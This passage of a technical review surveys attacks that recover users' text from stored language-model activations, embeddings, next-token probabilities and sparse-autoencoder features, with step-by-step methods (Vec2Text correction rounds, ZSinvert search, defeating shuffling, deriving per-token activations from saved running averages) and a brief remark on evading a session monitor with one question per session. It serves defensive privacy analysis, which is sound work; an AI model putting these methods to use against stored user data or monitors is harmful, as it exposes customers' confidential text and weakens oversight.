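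With 1,000 adjustments and up to 2,000 candidates per token, the method recovered 66.9 per cent of 450 ten-token web texts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and up to 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5 per cent of 200 texts. Some of the improvement comes from brute force, since GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and the more accurate setting can test up to a fifth of them. In a direct comparison on 100 texts, SipIt recovered all 100 in 0.65 seconds per token, while the new method recovered 96 per cent in about 30 seconds per token.

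This method is a step back as an attack, but it makes errors easy to study. After choosing a token, the method runs it through the model and measures the squared difference between its activation and the stored one. As long as every token is right, the running total of these differences stays around $10^{-11}$, which is rounding error. The total jumps at the first wrong token and keeps rising, because all later activations depend on a wrong prefix. By the end of the text, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude. An attacker can therefore tell, without seeing the original, whether they have the exact text and where the first mistake is. SipIt's matching test serves the same purpose, since no later candidate should match after a wrong token.

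The errors were mostly in very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Embeddings of common words lie close together, so a small inaccuracy can make the method pick the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits lie further apart, and the method rarely missed them. These errors do little to protect the customer, because a reader can fill in a missing "the" but could not have guessed a missing name. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary prose, although they did not test this.

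### Reading prompts on a shared model

Few people own the hardware to run a model with 65 billion parameters, so in collaborative inference, several participants each run some of the layers and pass every token's activations to the next participant. PETALS, a system from Hugging Face and Yandex Research, does this over the internet. Only the participant who asked the question handles the text.

In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how much of the prompt a participant can read if they run their own layers correctly but keep a copy of the activations they receive. The model is public, so this participant knows the weights of the earlier layers. In the main experiment, four participants shared Llama-65B. The attacker came last and received activations that had already passed through 60 layers.

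The attack begins by adjusting the embeddings of all tokens together, with a penalty for moving far from the embeddings of real tokens. Without the penalty, the search tends to end at embeddings that produce almost the right activations but correspond to garbled text. Then, at each position from left to right, the attack tests the ten tokens nearest to the adjusted embedding and ten more that a smaller model, Llama-7B, predicts are likely to come next. It keeps the token that best fits the activation.

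Qu and colleagues' method recovered 88.4 per cent of the tokens in 150 airline reviews, while the best earlier method recovered 22.8 per cent. It recovered more than 90 per cent on medical records and on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Qu and colleagues don't give the lengths of their prompts, but one review they print is a little over 100 words long. The method recovered most of that review word for word, but changed the flight number JP650 to "pp250".

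The attack missed many other key terms in the airline reviews besides that flight number, fully recovering only 66 per cent of names and other key terms, against more than 95 per cent in the medical and legal texts. The measure is strict, because names often span several tokens and one wrong token makes the whole name count as lost. Even so, distinctive words, which were the easiest to recover from GPT-2's last layer, are not the easiest in every attack.

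The attack chose the correct token 99.2 per cent of the time when that token was among the candidates it tested. In about one case in ten, the correct token wasn't among them. Nearly all the errors therefore came from an incomplete search rather than from activations that fitted two tokens equally well, and an attacker with more computing power could test more candidates.

Keeping some of the weights secret made little difference. Many companies adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Qu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the public model but not the weights added to the earlier layers. Their attack alternated between estimating the text and estimating the missing weights, and it still recovered 85.4 per cent of tokens from Guanaco-65B, a chatbot adapted from Llama in this way. A provider that uses an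 adapted public model as a sidecar should not expect the adaptation to protect stored activations.

### Whether deeper layers hide the wording

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested whether later layers lose the exact wording of a text, which seems plausible because those layers represent more abstract properties. One attacker they consider is an outside safety auditor who receives activations to look for misuse and secretly stores them.

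The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, on 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the recovered text is missing tokens from the original or contains extra ones.

| Layer | Prompts recovered exactly | F1 score for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Depth clearly affects this attack, but most of the wording is recoverable even near the end of the model. The F1 score rises between layers 16 and 24. The model computes layer 24 entirely from layer 16, so layer 24 cannot contain anything about the text that layer 16 lacks, and the higher score must be due to the search. Dong and colleagues suspect the same, since their search stopped improving after 20,000 steps at layer 16 but kept improving until about step 30,000 at layer 24.

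The search is harder in deep layers because it requires computing how a small change in an embedding affects an activation many layers later, and these effects multiply from layer to layer. When Dong and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly, the computed effects were already around $10^{12}$ at layer 8, which makes any adjustment very inaccurate. For deep layers, they instead describe each embedding as a mixture of about 4,000 basic directions and limit the size of the proportions.

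Depth hinders other attacks less. Qu and colleagues' accuracy on the airline reviews fell only from 93.2 per cent after 16 layers to 87.5 per cent after 64. SipIt took slightly longer at the last layer than at the first, in tests with prompts of 20 to 200 tokens. A late layer may therefore increase the computation an attack needs, but a provider can't rely on it to hide the text.

Attackers can recover long texts too. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical question from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 score of 86.9. They also tried to recover prompts from Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, using the 50 longest from each of two collections of coding problems. They recovered 64 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other without error.

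The same researchers tested an attacker who has no access to the model's weights but collects texts with their activations and trains a second model to translate activations into text. With about 9,500 training examples on general topics, the translator reached an F1 score of 90.8 on long mental-health questions to Llama-3.3-70B, but only 60.4 on coding problems, which were less like its training data. Its output tends to be fluent but may omit whole sentences.

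### Noise, rounding and shuffling

A provider could also distort the activations. When Qu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every number, the attack still recovered 79.5 per cent of tokens. When they instead rounded each number to 8 bits, it recovered 78.9 per cent. Rounding to 4 bits reduced this to 28.9 per cent, and the attack recovered fewer than one in a hundred names and key terms. But 4-bit rounding also made the model's answers much worse. Their perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text looks to a language model, rose from 4.8 to 28.3.

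Dong and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their translator. When they randomly set at least 70 per cent of the numbers in each activation to zero, the model did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam, yet the recovered texts still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. Even so, much of the wording was probably lost, because similarity scores in the 70s elsewhere in their results went with F1 scores below 45.

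They also added noise from a Laplace distribution, a standard way of providing differential privacy. Their translator still worked at noise levels that only mildly affected the model's exam results. Their other attack, which adjusts embeddings, recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest noise level they tried. A provider that tested this defence only against the embedding-adjusting attack would have thought it was safe.

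Random noise protects the text less than its size suggests. In an activation with 4,096 numbers, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves the whole activation by about $\sqrt{4{,}096}\,\sigma = 64\sigma$. But an attacker who picks the nearest candidate is misled only if the noise pushes the activation more than halfway towards a wrong one, and the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of only $\sigma$. Suppose two candidates are a distance of 1 apart and $\sigma$ is 0.1. The noise moves the activation by about 6.4, far more than the $\Delta/2$ that SipIt's guarantee allows, yet the attacker picks the wrong candidate only about three times in ten million. The attacker does have to compare all the candidates, because none matches closely any more.

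Both studies evaluated these defences mainly by their effect on the model's output, because in collaborative inference the next participant has to continue from the distorted activations. A provider that monitors sessions can instead finish the session with exact activations and distort only the copy it stores. Rounding that copy to 4 bits doesn't harm the customer's answers, though it may reduce what the monitor can detect.

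Shuffling is a weaker defence. If the provider stores a session's activations in random order, the attacker can try every token in the vocabulary as the first one, look for a match among all the stored activations, and then do the same for the second token. If the provider keeps the activations in order but secretly rearranges the 4,096 numbers within each, the attacker can sort the numbers in each stored activation and each candidate activation by size, then compare the sorted lists. This works because two different activations will hardly ever contain the same 4,096 values, at least when the provider stores them at full precision.

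### What the attacks need

The attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the model, but all of them start from a separate activation for each token.

| Attack | Model weights | Layer | Precision | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SipIt | Yes | Any one layer, if the attacker knows which | Guaranteed for errors below $\Delta/2$ | Yes |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | Yes | Tested on the last layer of GPT-2 Small | Tested only without added noise or rounding | Yes |
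| Qu and colleagues | Public weights, but not the LoRA additions | After 16 to 64 layers of Llama-65B | Works at 8 bits, mostly fails at 4 | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues, adjusting embeddings | Yes, or those of a closely related model with much poorer results | Layers 2 to 32 of Llama-2-7B | Fails with Laplace noise | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues, trained translator | No, but needs texts paired with activations | Tested on middle layers | Tolerates some noise | Yes |

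Pooling removes the separate activations. In the toy example, the average of the three stored activations is (0.37, 0.6), which the attacker can't compare with the first row of candidates. They could still compute the average for all 64 possible texts and look for the one that fits. But SipIt no longer works for a real session, because the attacker would have to guess the whole text at once.

An attacker could instead adjust the embeddings of a whole text until its pooled vector matches the stored one, but the pooled vector contains much less information about each token. When the provider keeps every activation, the attacker has 4,096 stored numbers for the 4,096 unknown numbers in each token's embedding. If the provider keeps only one average for 1,000 tokens, the attacker has to work out about 4 million unknown numbers from 4,096 stored ones. Many combinations of embeddings will fit equally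 well, and most of them won't correspond to any sensible text.

The trained translator is the most likely of these attacks to still work in some form after pooling, because it doesn't compare activations position by position and an attacker could train a version that takes a single vector as input.

### Handling activations before and after pooling

The attacks on early, middle and late layers all support the advice of Nikolaou and colleagues to treat token-level activations as the user's text. In practice, this means giving both the same access controls and deletion deadline.

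The deadline has to cover copies kept for other purposes. While a model writes an answer, it keeps a key-value cache, which stores numbers computed from the activations of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to process those tokens again. Dong and colleagues say their attacks can extend to this cache. Engineers who train a sparse autoencoder or a probe on customers' sessions may also save large numbers of activations to disk. An outside auditor who receives activations instead of text has in effect received the customer's text.

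Pooled vectors can also give the separate activations away if the provider saves them too often. Suppose a monitor keeps a running average of the activations and stores a copy after every token. If $v_t$ is the average after $t$ tokens, then

$$h_t = t\,v_t - (t-1)\,v_{t-1}$$

so anyone with two successive copies can calculate the activation of the token between them, and with all the copies they can run SipIt as before. Storing a copy after each message rather than each token would reveal only the average for that message, but for a message of one or two words that is nearly as bad. The provider can avoid this by overwriting the running average in memory and storing only the final vector.

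## Recovering the text from a single vector

Once a provider has pooled a session's activations into one vector and deleted the originals, an attacker can't recover the text token by token. Researchers have mostly studied this problem on text embeddings, which search tools use to find passages about a given subject. A model called an embedder turns each passage into one vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and it is trained to give passages with similar meanings similar vectors.

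Unlike a text embedding, a session vector would be built from a chat model's internal activations. But both compress a passage into a fixed number of values, and both have to be similar for similar texts, which lets an attacker improve a guess step by step. Attacks on embeddings are therefore a useful guide to what someone could do with a stolen session vector.

### Guess, embed, compare and correct

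Until 2023, attacks on embeddings recovered at best a rough, unordered set of words. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced Vec2Text, which often recovers a short passage exactly. The attacker must be able to submit texts to the embedder, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can, but doesn't need its weights. They look for the text whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as the stolen vector $v$,

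$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(E(x), v)$$

where $E$ is now the embedder and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Nobody can try every possible text, so Vec2Text works in rounds.

1. Embed several million texts and use them to train a model that guesses a text from its vector.
2. Use this model to guess a text for the stolen vector.
3. Embed the guess and compare the result with the stolen vector.
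4. Give a second model, the corrector, both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess. The corrector writes an improved text.
5. Go back to step 3 with the improved text, and repeat up to 50 times.

One of the test sentences was about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had his name and country right, but gave his birth date as 11 August 1974 and his birthplace as Erlangen. The second guess corrected the year and his profession, and the third corrected the day and the town. The fourth added a missing comma, which was the only remaining mistake.

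Morris and colleagues tested the method on 32-token passages from Wikipedia, using GTR-base, an open embedder whose vectors have 768 numbers. The first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, the method recovered 40.6 per cent of the texts exactly, and 92 per cent when the search kept several candidate texts in each round instead of one. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 94 per cent from repeating the test with the published models.

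Text is much easier to recover with access to the embedder. In a separate comparison, a corrector that could embed its guesses got 52 per cent of texts exactly right after 50 rounds, compared with 4.2 per cent for one that couldn't. Where access is sold, the cost is hardly an obstacle, since Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding 5 million training documents at $35. But a monitoring system, unlike an embedding service, has no reason to return vectors to its customers, so someone who stole its stored vectors would also need a copy of the encoder.

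Vec2Text often recovers names even when it gets other words wrong. It recovered 26 per cent of 32-token extracts from hospital notes exactly, but 89 per cent of the full names, which were fake patient names inserted into the notes. Seputis and colleagues tried it on passwords from a 2015 leak, using OpenAI's embedder text-embedding-ada-002. It recovered 36 per cent of the weak passwords, 22 per cent of the medium and 4 per cent of the strong. However, they embedded each password by itself, and a password that takes up ten tokens of a long session would have much less influence on the vector.

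### How recovery falls with length

Exact recovery becomes rare well before a text is as long as a typical session. With text-embedding-ada-002, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9 per cent of 32-token passages exactly, but only 8 per cent of passages averaging 81 tokens. Many words in the longer reconstructions were still correct, with a token F1 score of 84.

The next table gives F1 scores for the same embedder on several collections, from the original study and from the repetition by Seputis and colleagues.

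| Collection | Average length in tokens | Original F1 | Repeated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 15.7 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Signal1M | 23.7 | 92.5 | 80.1 |
| MS MARCO | 72.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Natural Questions | 94.7 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| Robust04 | 127.3 | 54.5 | 43.9 |
| TREC-News | 128.0 | 51.5 | 36.4 |

The collections also differ in subject and style, so length may not explain the whole decline. The training texts came from MS MARCO, where the two studies' results nearly match.

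An F1 score around 50 is weak evidence that an attacker has recovered the text, because F1 ignores word order and gives credit for words like "the". On the 32-token Wikipedia passages, an older attack that recovers only an unordered set of words scored 51, though its output shared almost no phrases with the original. At 128 tokens, an attacker may know many of the words in a passage without knowing who did what to whom.

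The attack's success also depends on the text lengths used to train the inverter. Seputis and colleagues had access only to the inverter that Morris and colleagues had trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. When they used it on 32-token texts, it recovered 4.8 per cent of them exactly. The original study's 60.9 per cent came from a separate inverter for short texts. Seputis and colleagues have no clear explanation for such a large gap. An attacker would probably need to train inverters for several lengths.

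Newer commercial embedders are not obviously safer. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes applied Vec2Text to texts of 60 to 80 characters, or very roughly 15 to 20 tokens. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 24.5 per cent of general instructions and 47.4 per cent of instructions about health exactly, apart from capitalisation, compared with 11.1 and 14.8 per cent from GTR-base.

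These rates are lower than the original 92 per cent partly because the search was much shorter, with at most five rounds and one candidate per round. Each embedder also had only one training run, so the ranking of embedders could change if the training were repeated. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that the health instructions may have been easier because many follow the same pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. If so, a session in which staff fill in a standard template would be at more risk than most sessions of the same length.

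### Recovering the gist without the wording

Vec2Text needs a new inverter for each embedder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids this with ZSinvert, in which an ordinary language model writes the text, guided by the stolen vector.

The attacker starts the language model with the prompt "tell me a story". At each step, the model generates its 30 most likely next tokens for each unfinished text. The attacker embeds all the extended texts and keeps the 30 whose vectors are closest to the stolen one. The attacker then uses the best result in a new prompt to request a similar sentence, and repeats the search. Finally, a correction model combines several attempts into one text. Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model once, on attempts to recover 400 documents from one embedder's vectors, and it also improved the results for three other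 embedders. Inverting a vector took about 90 seconds on one graphics processor.

ZSinvert recovers fewer of the exact words than Vec2Text, with F1 scores between 50 and 60 on 32-token web passages. But word overlap is a poor measure of harm, because a reconstruction can reveal the same facts in different words. One passage gave the cost of removing a 45-foot tree as around $450. The reconstruction was phrased differently, but it had both numbers right and linked the price to removing the tree. If the passage had been a confidential offer, the attacker would have learned the price and what it was for.

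Zhang and colleagues also reconstructed the openings of internal emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. By this test, between 82 and 92 per cent of emails leaked information, depending on the embedder. The test is easy to meet, since revealing the general subject would be enough. Still, one reconstruction with badly garbled grammar revealed that the recipient had been promoted to MD. The embedder with the highest leakage rate had a word-overlap (F1) score of only 21.6, so a provider can't conclude from a low score that a vector is safe.

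Recovery of the gist may also decline less with text length than recovery of the exact wording. For one embedder, ZSinvert's F1 score stayed between 48 and 53 for texts of 16, 32, 64 and 128 tokens. However, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the reconstructions and those of the originals fell from 0.81 to 0.73 as the texts got longer.

### When the attacker can't run the encoder

Both attacks require the attacker to embed their own guesses, which a thief who has stolen only the database can't do directly. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that translates vectors from an unknown embedder into the vectors that a public embedder would have produced for the same texts. The attacker can then apply an existing attack to the translations.

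The attacker trains a translator on the stolen vectors and the public embedder's vectors for unrelated texts, so they don't need vectors of the same text from both embedders. The translator must meet three conditions: a second network cannot distinguish the translations from the public embedder's real vectors, translating a vector there and back returns the original, and two vectors that were similar before translation are about equally similar afterwards. This can work because different embedders arrange texts in much the same pattern, even though the individual numbers in their vectors have nothing in common.

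In the main tests, Jha and colleagues used a million vectors from each embedder, all from 64-token texts. They compared each translated vector with 8,192 vectors from the public embedder, and the nearest one belonged to the right text in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of embedders. When they applied the same translators to patient records, which were unlike the training texts, the nearest vector was right 60 per cent of the time for one pair of embedders and 1 per cent for another. Jha and colleagues report that the translations reveal enough to classify documents and infer facts about them, such as the topic of an email.

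Keeping the encoder secret may therefore protect session vectors less than a provider hopes. The secret renumbering of features described earlier preserves all the similarities between one customer's vectors, which vec2vec relies on. A separate key for each customer should make the attack harder, because the thief would have far fewer vectors to learn each translation from. The attack also may not work on session vectors at all. Jha and colleagues expect a common pattern among networks trained with the same objective, and a sparse autoencoder has a different objective from a text embedder.

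### Recovering a prompt from next-token probabilities

A chat model's last step converts the final activation of the last token into a probability for every token that could come next. Anyone who has this activation and the model's output weights can compute the probabilities. A provider that stored the activation as a session vector would therefore be exposed to attacks that recover text from those probabilities.

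Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, were the first to recover text this way. They trained a model on 2.3 million prompts, each paired with the probabilities that Llama-2 7B computed for the next token. Their model exactly recovered 27 per cent of test prompts, which were at most 64 tokens long. On two narrower collections of prompts, the rate fell to 10.5 per cent for coding requests and 6.3 per cent for conversations with an assistant.

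This is possible because most of the 32,000 probabilities are tiny and have almost no effect on the model's answer, but they still vary with the earlier text. When the researchers replaced a single word in a Wikipedia article with a synonym, they could still detect the change in the probabilities many words later.

SODA, the search method of Skapars and colleagues, uses the model itself instead of a trained inverter. It treats each unknown token as a mixture of every token in the vocabulary, runs the mixtures through the model, and adjusts the proportions until the model's scores for the next token match the observed ones. It occasionally restarts with random proportions to avoid getting stuck. It exactly recovered 79.5 per cent of random prompts of up to ten tokens, compared with 3.9 per cent for an older kind of trained inverter.

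Natural text is easier to recover than random tokens. On a model with 33 million parameters, SODA recovered 87.6 per cent of Reddit comments and 95.7 per cent of children's stories, both cut to the same short lengths. The model was trained on similar stories, which may explain the difference. With several restarts, SODA recovered natural texts of up to 17 tokens.

The method rarely recovers the exact text. On 5,000 synthetic chatbot messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained personal details, it recovered none exactly. It did recover 139 tokens of personal information, including some from passwords and identity card numbers, but this was less than 1 per cent of what the messages contained.

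Skapars and colleagues list other limits. The attacker needs the model's weights and must either specify the prompt's length or repeat the search for every plausible length. If the search fails, the attacker can't tell whether the length was wrong or the search missed the answer. The tests only covered models with up to 3 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method would work on a large commercial model.

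### Turning an activation into a description

Interpretability researchers have built tools that describe an activation in ordinary language, to help them understand what a model is computing. An attacker could use the same tools to find out what a customer was writing about.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of the activation. The second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation accurately. The rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

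The descriptions can reveal things the user never stated, such as their gender or occupation, and a model's mistakes about the user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had wrongly represented the user as a native Russian speaker. A stored activation could encode false information about a user that appears nowhere in the text.

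The descriptions usually get the theme right but are unreliable on details. Given a text about a royal dynasty, for example, the tool might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Someone with only a single pooled vector can't make this check, because there are no neighbouring tokens to compare.

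*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the error rate for other tools of this type. It tested Patchscopes, which inserts one token's activation into a language model and asks a question about it, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the answers were right 38 per cent of the time on average, counting an answer as right if it appeared in any of several outputs, one for each layer where the activation could be inserted. With a single output, between 6 and 16 per cent were right, depending on the type of question. Not every error is due to the activation, since the same model got only 64 per cent right when it read the original text.

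To test whether these tools reveal anything about the model beyond the text it was given, Li and colleagues trained inverters to reconstruct the input text from the model's activations. The inverters reproduced the text closely from the activations of all tokens, and less closely from a single activation. A model then answered the questions using only the reconstructed text. With text recovered from a single activation, it got 44 per cent of the currency questions right, compared with 82 per cent with the original text. For questions about which constellation a star belongs to, the figures were 5 and 43 per cent. Some facts about the input can evidently be recovered from a single activation much better than others.

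Further tests showed that the tools' answers often came from the describing model's general knowledge rather than from the activation. This hinders attackers, but it also puts customers at risk. An investigator who runs such a tool on a stored vector could get a fluent, specific account of a session that is partly invented, and the customer would struggle to disprove it because the text has been deleted.

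### From 128 tokens to a whole session

The table compares the attacks on single vectors. The results are not directly comparable, because the studies used different texts.

| Attack | Vector | Attacker's access | Text length | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, Morris and colleagues | Embedding, GTR-base | Queries to the embedder and 5 million training texts | 32 tokens | 92% exact |
| The same | Embedding, text-embedding-ada-002 | Queries and training texts | About 81 tokens | 8% exact, F1 of 84 |
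| Vec2Text with a short search, Elaasar and Lopes | Embedding, text-embedding-3-small | Queries and 8.8 million training texts | 60 to 80 characters | 24.5% exact for general instructions |
| ZSinvert, Zhang and colleagues | Embeddings from four open embedders | Queries only | 16 to 128 tokens | Approximate, F1 of about 50 to 60 |
| vec2vec, Jha and colleagues | Embeddings from an unknown embedder | A large set of stolen vectors, no queries | 64 tokens in training | Approximate, such as the topic |
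| *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues | Next-token probabilities | Prompts paired with probabilities | Up to 64 tokens | 27% exact |
| SODA, Skapars and colleagues | Next-token scores | Model weights | Up to 17 tokens | Exact for many short texts |
| Natural language autoencoder, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | One activation | Activations and a copy of the model | Varies | Usually the theme, with some false details |

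None of these studies inverts a vector pooled over a session of thousands of tokens. Vec2Text and ZSinvert recover texts of at most 128 tokens, and Morris and colleagues left longer texts to future work, although they noted that people routinely embed them. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical question, but they used a separate activation for every token.

The vector's size does limit how much text can be recovered from a very long session. A vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each holds 12,288 bits. If ordinary prose needs about 4 bits per token, as estimated earlier, the vector can hold at most about 3,000 tokens of it. So nobody could recover the full text of a 100,000-token session from such a vector, though someone might still learn the session's subject, which takes very few bits.

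Many sessions are much shorter than that, however. A single 16-token question is the kind of text that Vec2Text recovers best. Long sessions can also become vulnerable if the provider stores a vector for every 128 tokens, the section length that Goodfire used. A 10,000-token session would then be stored as about 80 vectors, and attackers have already recovered the gist of passages of that length from their embeddings.

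The provider could store a vector only once it covers a minimum number of tokens. If the provider kept no record of shorter sessions, an attacker could avoid the monitor by asking one question per session. The provider would do better to pool several short sessions from the same account into one vector, although it would then no longer know which session triggered an alert.

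## What sparse features reveal, with and without reconstruction

The attacks described so far start from raw activations or text embeddings. To make a session vector, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) first converts each activation into a short list of active features, which are then pooled. The SAE step does not necessarily discard the wording and keep only the concepts.

The evidence only partly supports that idea. If the provider stores a separate feature list for each token, an attacker can probably recover the text much as they would from hidden states. A pooled vector reveals far less of the wording, but an attacker can still use it to learn what a session was about, confirm that it contained a suspected document, or link two accounts.

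### Working backwards from one token's features

Suppose the provider stores each token's active features and their values. An attacker with the SAE's decoder can convert each token's list into $h'$, an approximation of the original activation $h$, and then try the token-by-token attacks on $h'$.

The approximation can be rough. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE that explained 71 per cent of the variance in a synthetic test. Its typical error was therefore $\sqrt{1 - 0.71}$, or about 54 per cent, of an activation's typical distance from the average. An error that large would almost certainly exceed the limit within which SipIt is guaranteed to work. But the earlier calculation with random noise showed that an attack can still work with errors well above its guaranteed limit.

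However, SAE errors seem to be larger for the details that customers most want to hide. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that an SAE for GPT-2 Small reconstructed single tokens less accurately the rarer they were in web text. Surnames and product codes often consist of rare tokens. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tested detectors that use activations to tell whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The detectors did worse on SAE reconstructions, and much of the lost signal was in $h - h'$, the part that the SAE discards. So storing features instead of activations removes some information about particular documents.

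Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal guaranteed that three models, including Llama-3-8B, still predict text better than uniform guessing when they run on reconstructions. This guarantee is weak, and it concerns the next token rather than the earlier ones an attacker wants. No published study appears to have run text inversion on SAE reconstructions and measured how much text it recovers.

An attacker who has the SAE's encoder may not need the reconstruction $h'$. They can run each candidate token through the model and the encoder, then compare the resulting features with the stored ones. The right token reproduces the stored features, apart from rounding, however inaccurate $h'$ would have been. This is SipIt's guess-and-check procedure with the SAE encoding added. It fails only when two candidates produce the same features with the same values.

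Nobody seems to have published a test of this attack either, but nothing obvious would stop it. Goodfire's SAE would complicate the attack slightly because it selects the strongest features across a whole passage, so the list for one token depends partly on later text. But the values of the selected features would still have to match.

A provider should therefore protect token-level feature lists in the same way as the text. Pooling stops this attack, as it stops SipIt.

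### Features that stand for words

How much of the wording survives pooling depends partly on what the features represent, and many represent words. Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that 35 to 45 per cent of the features in one public SAE for GPT-2 Small reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 per cent reconstruct common token pairs.

They trace this to the way SAEs learn. Training minimises average error, and some short sequences of tokens occur more than a million times as often as others. A token's activation also tends to resemble the one the model would compute for that token without any preceding text. The SAE can therefore reduce its error easily by memorising the most common tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) finds that token-level SAEs still favour surface features. It finds the same for a newer design that encourages neighbouring tokens to have consistent features, because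 that design also learns to reproduce the activations of individual tokens.

According to Dooms and Wilhelm, the most common tokens each get their own feature, while rarer tokens share one with others of similar meaning. A max-pooled session vector from such an SAE would partly be a list of the common words in the session, with a coarser record of the rest. For example, "invoice" might have its own feature, while "Lindqvist" might activate one that responds to many Scandinavian surnames.

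Larger SAEs may reveal more, because each feature responds to fewer tokens as the number of features grows. This evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, which is far smaller than the models companies now sell. Dooms and Wilhelm also built SAEs that handle individual tokens in a separate table, and fewer than 5 per cent of those SAEs' features responded strongly to any single token.

### Which features are active, and how strongly

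A provider could binarise the vector, keeping only which features were active. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) tested the same idea on images and found that it protected very little, even though it discards most of the numbers.

In the systems studied, a device runs the first layers of an image classifier and sends the resulting activation to a server, which runs the rest. To save bandwidth, the device sends only the largest entries, so the message consists of their positions and their values.

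Hoefler and colleagues tested the positions and the values separately. One version of the message contained only a 1 or a 0 for each position. Another contained the real values but put them at random positions, redrawn for each image. In the main tests, the device kept the largest 5 per cent of entries, which was 409 out of 8,192 for the smallest natural images.

The experiments used three image collections: TinyImageNet (small pictures of everyday things), Imagenette (larger pictures in ten classes), and FaceScrub (faces). They also tested two attackers. The first has the classifier and adjusts an image until its activation fits the message. The second also has similar images and uses them to train a decoder that turns messages into pictures.

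The table gives the second attacker's results. The scores measure structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 when the reconstruction is identical to the original. The last column shows how often a face-recognition program ranked the right person first out of 211 when given the reconstruction.

| What the attacker sees | TinyImageNet | Imagenette | FaceScrub | Right person first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
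| The whole activation | 0.559 | 0.561 | 0.840 | 38.4% |
| Positions and values of the top 5% | 0.435 | 0.420 | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 0.428 | 0.400 | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Values at random positions | 0.145 | 0.216 | 0.290 | 1.1% |
| Random positions, no values | 0.142 | 0.214 | 0.276 | 0.6% |

Removing the values made almost no difference. Moving them to random positions made the reconstructions almost as poor as those in the last row, where the message contains nothing about the image. Hoefler and colleagues also gave the values to attackers designed for unordered lists, with at least nine times as many parameters. These attackers did no better than always guessing the average image.

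Even when the decoder trained only on other people's faces, it led the program to the right person 20.8 per cent of the time, about 44 times the chance rate. The right person was among the top five 45.3 per cent of the time.

The first attacker recovered almost nothing from positions alone, scoring 0.059 on TinyImageNet and 0.076 on the faces. It did better on the faces when Hoefler and colleagues shuffled the positions in blocks, which suggests that its search was poor rather than that the information was missing. An audit using only this attacker would have wrongly cleared the system. With only 100 training images, the second attacker scored 0.173 on TinyImageNet, and a decoder trained on some classes of object worked just as well on others.

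Keeping fewer entries reduced leakage less than it reduced bandwidth. When only the top 2 per cent are kept, their positions take up 0.141 bits per activation entry, compared with 16 for the whole activation, a reduction by a factor of more than 100. The attacker still scored 0.349 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.142 for an attacker who learns nothing about the image, so about half of the leakage from the whole activation remained. The positions also carried most of the leakage at four depths in the network and in four different networks.

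### Pooling the positions

An additional test by Hoefler and colleagues is more encouraging for session vectors. An image classifier applies the same detectors at every location in an image, much as an SAE applies the same features to every token. When the message contained only the number of places where each detector was active, not their locations, the score fell from 0.428 to 0.158, close to the 0.142 achievable with no information.

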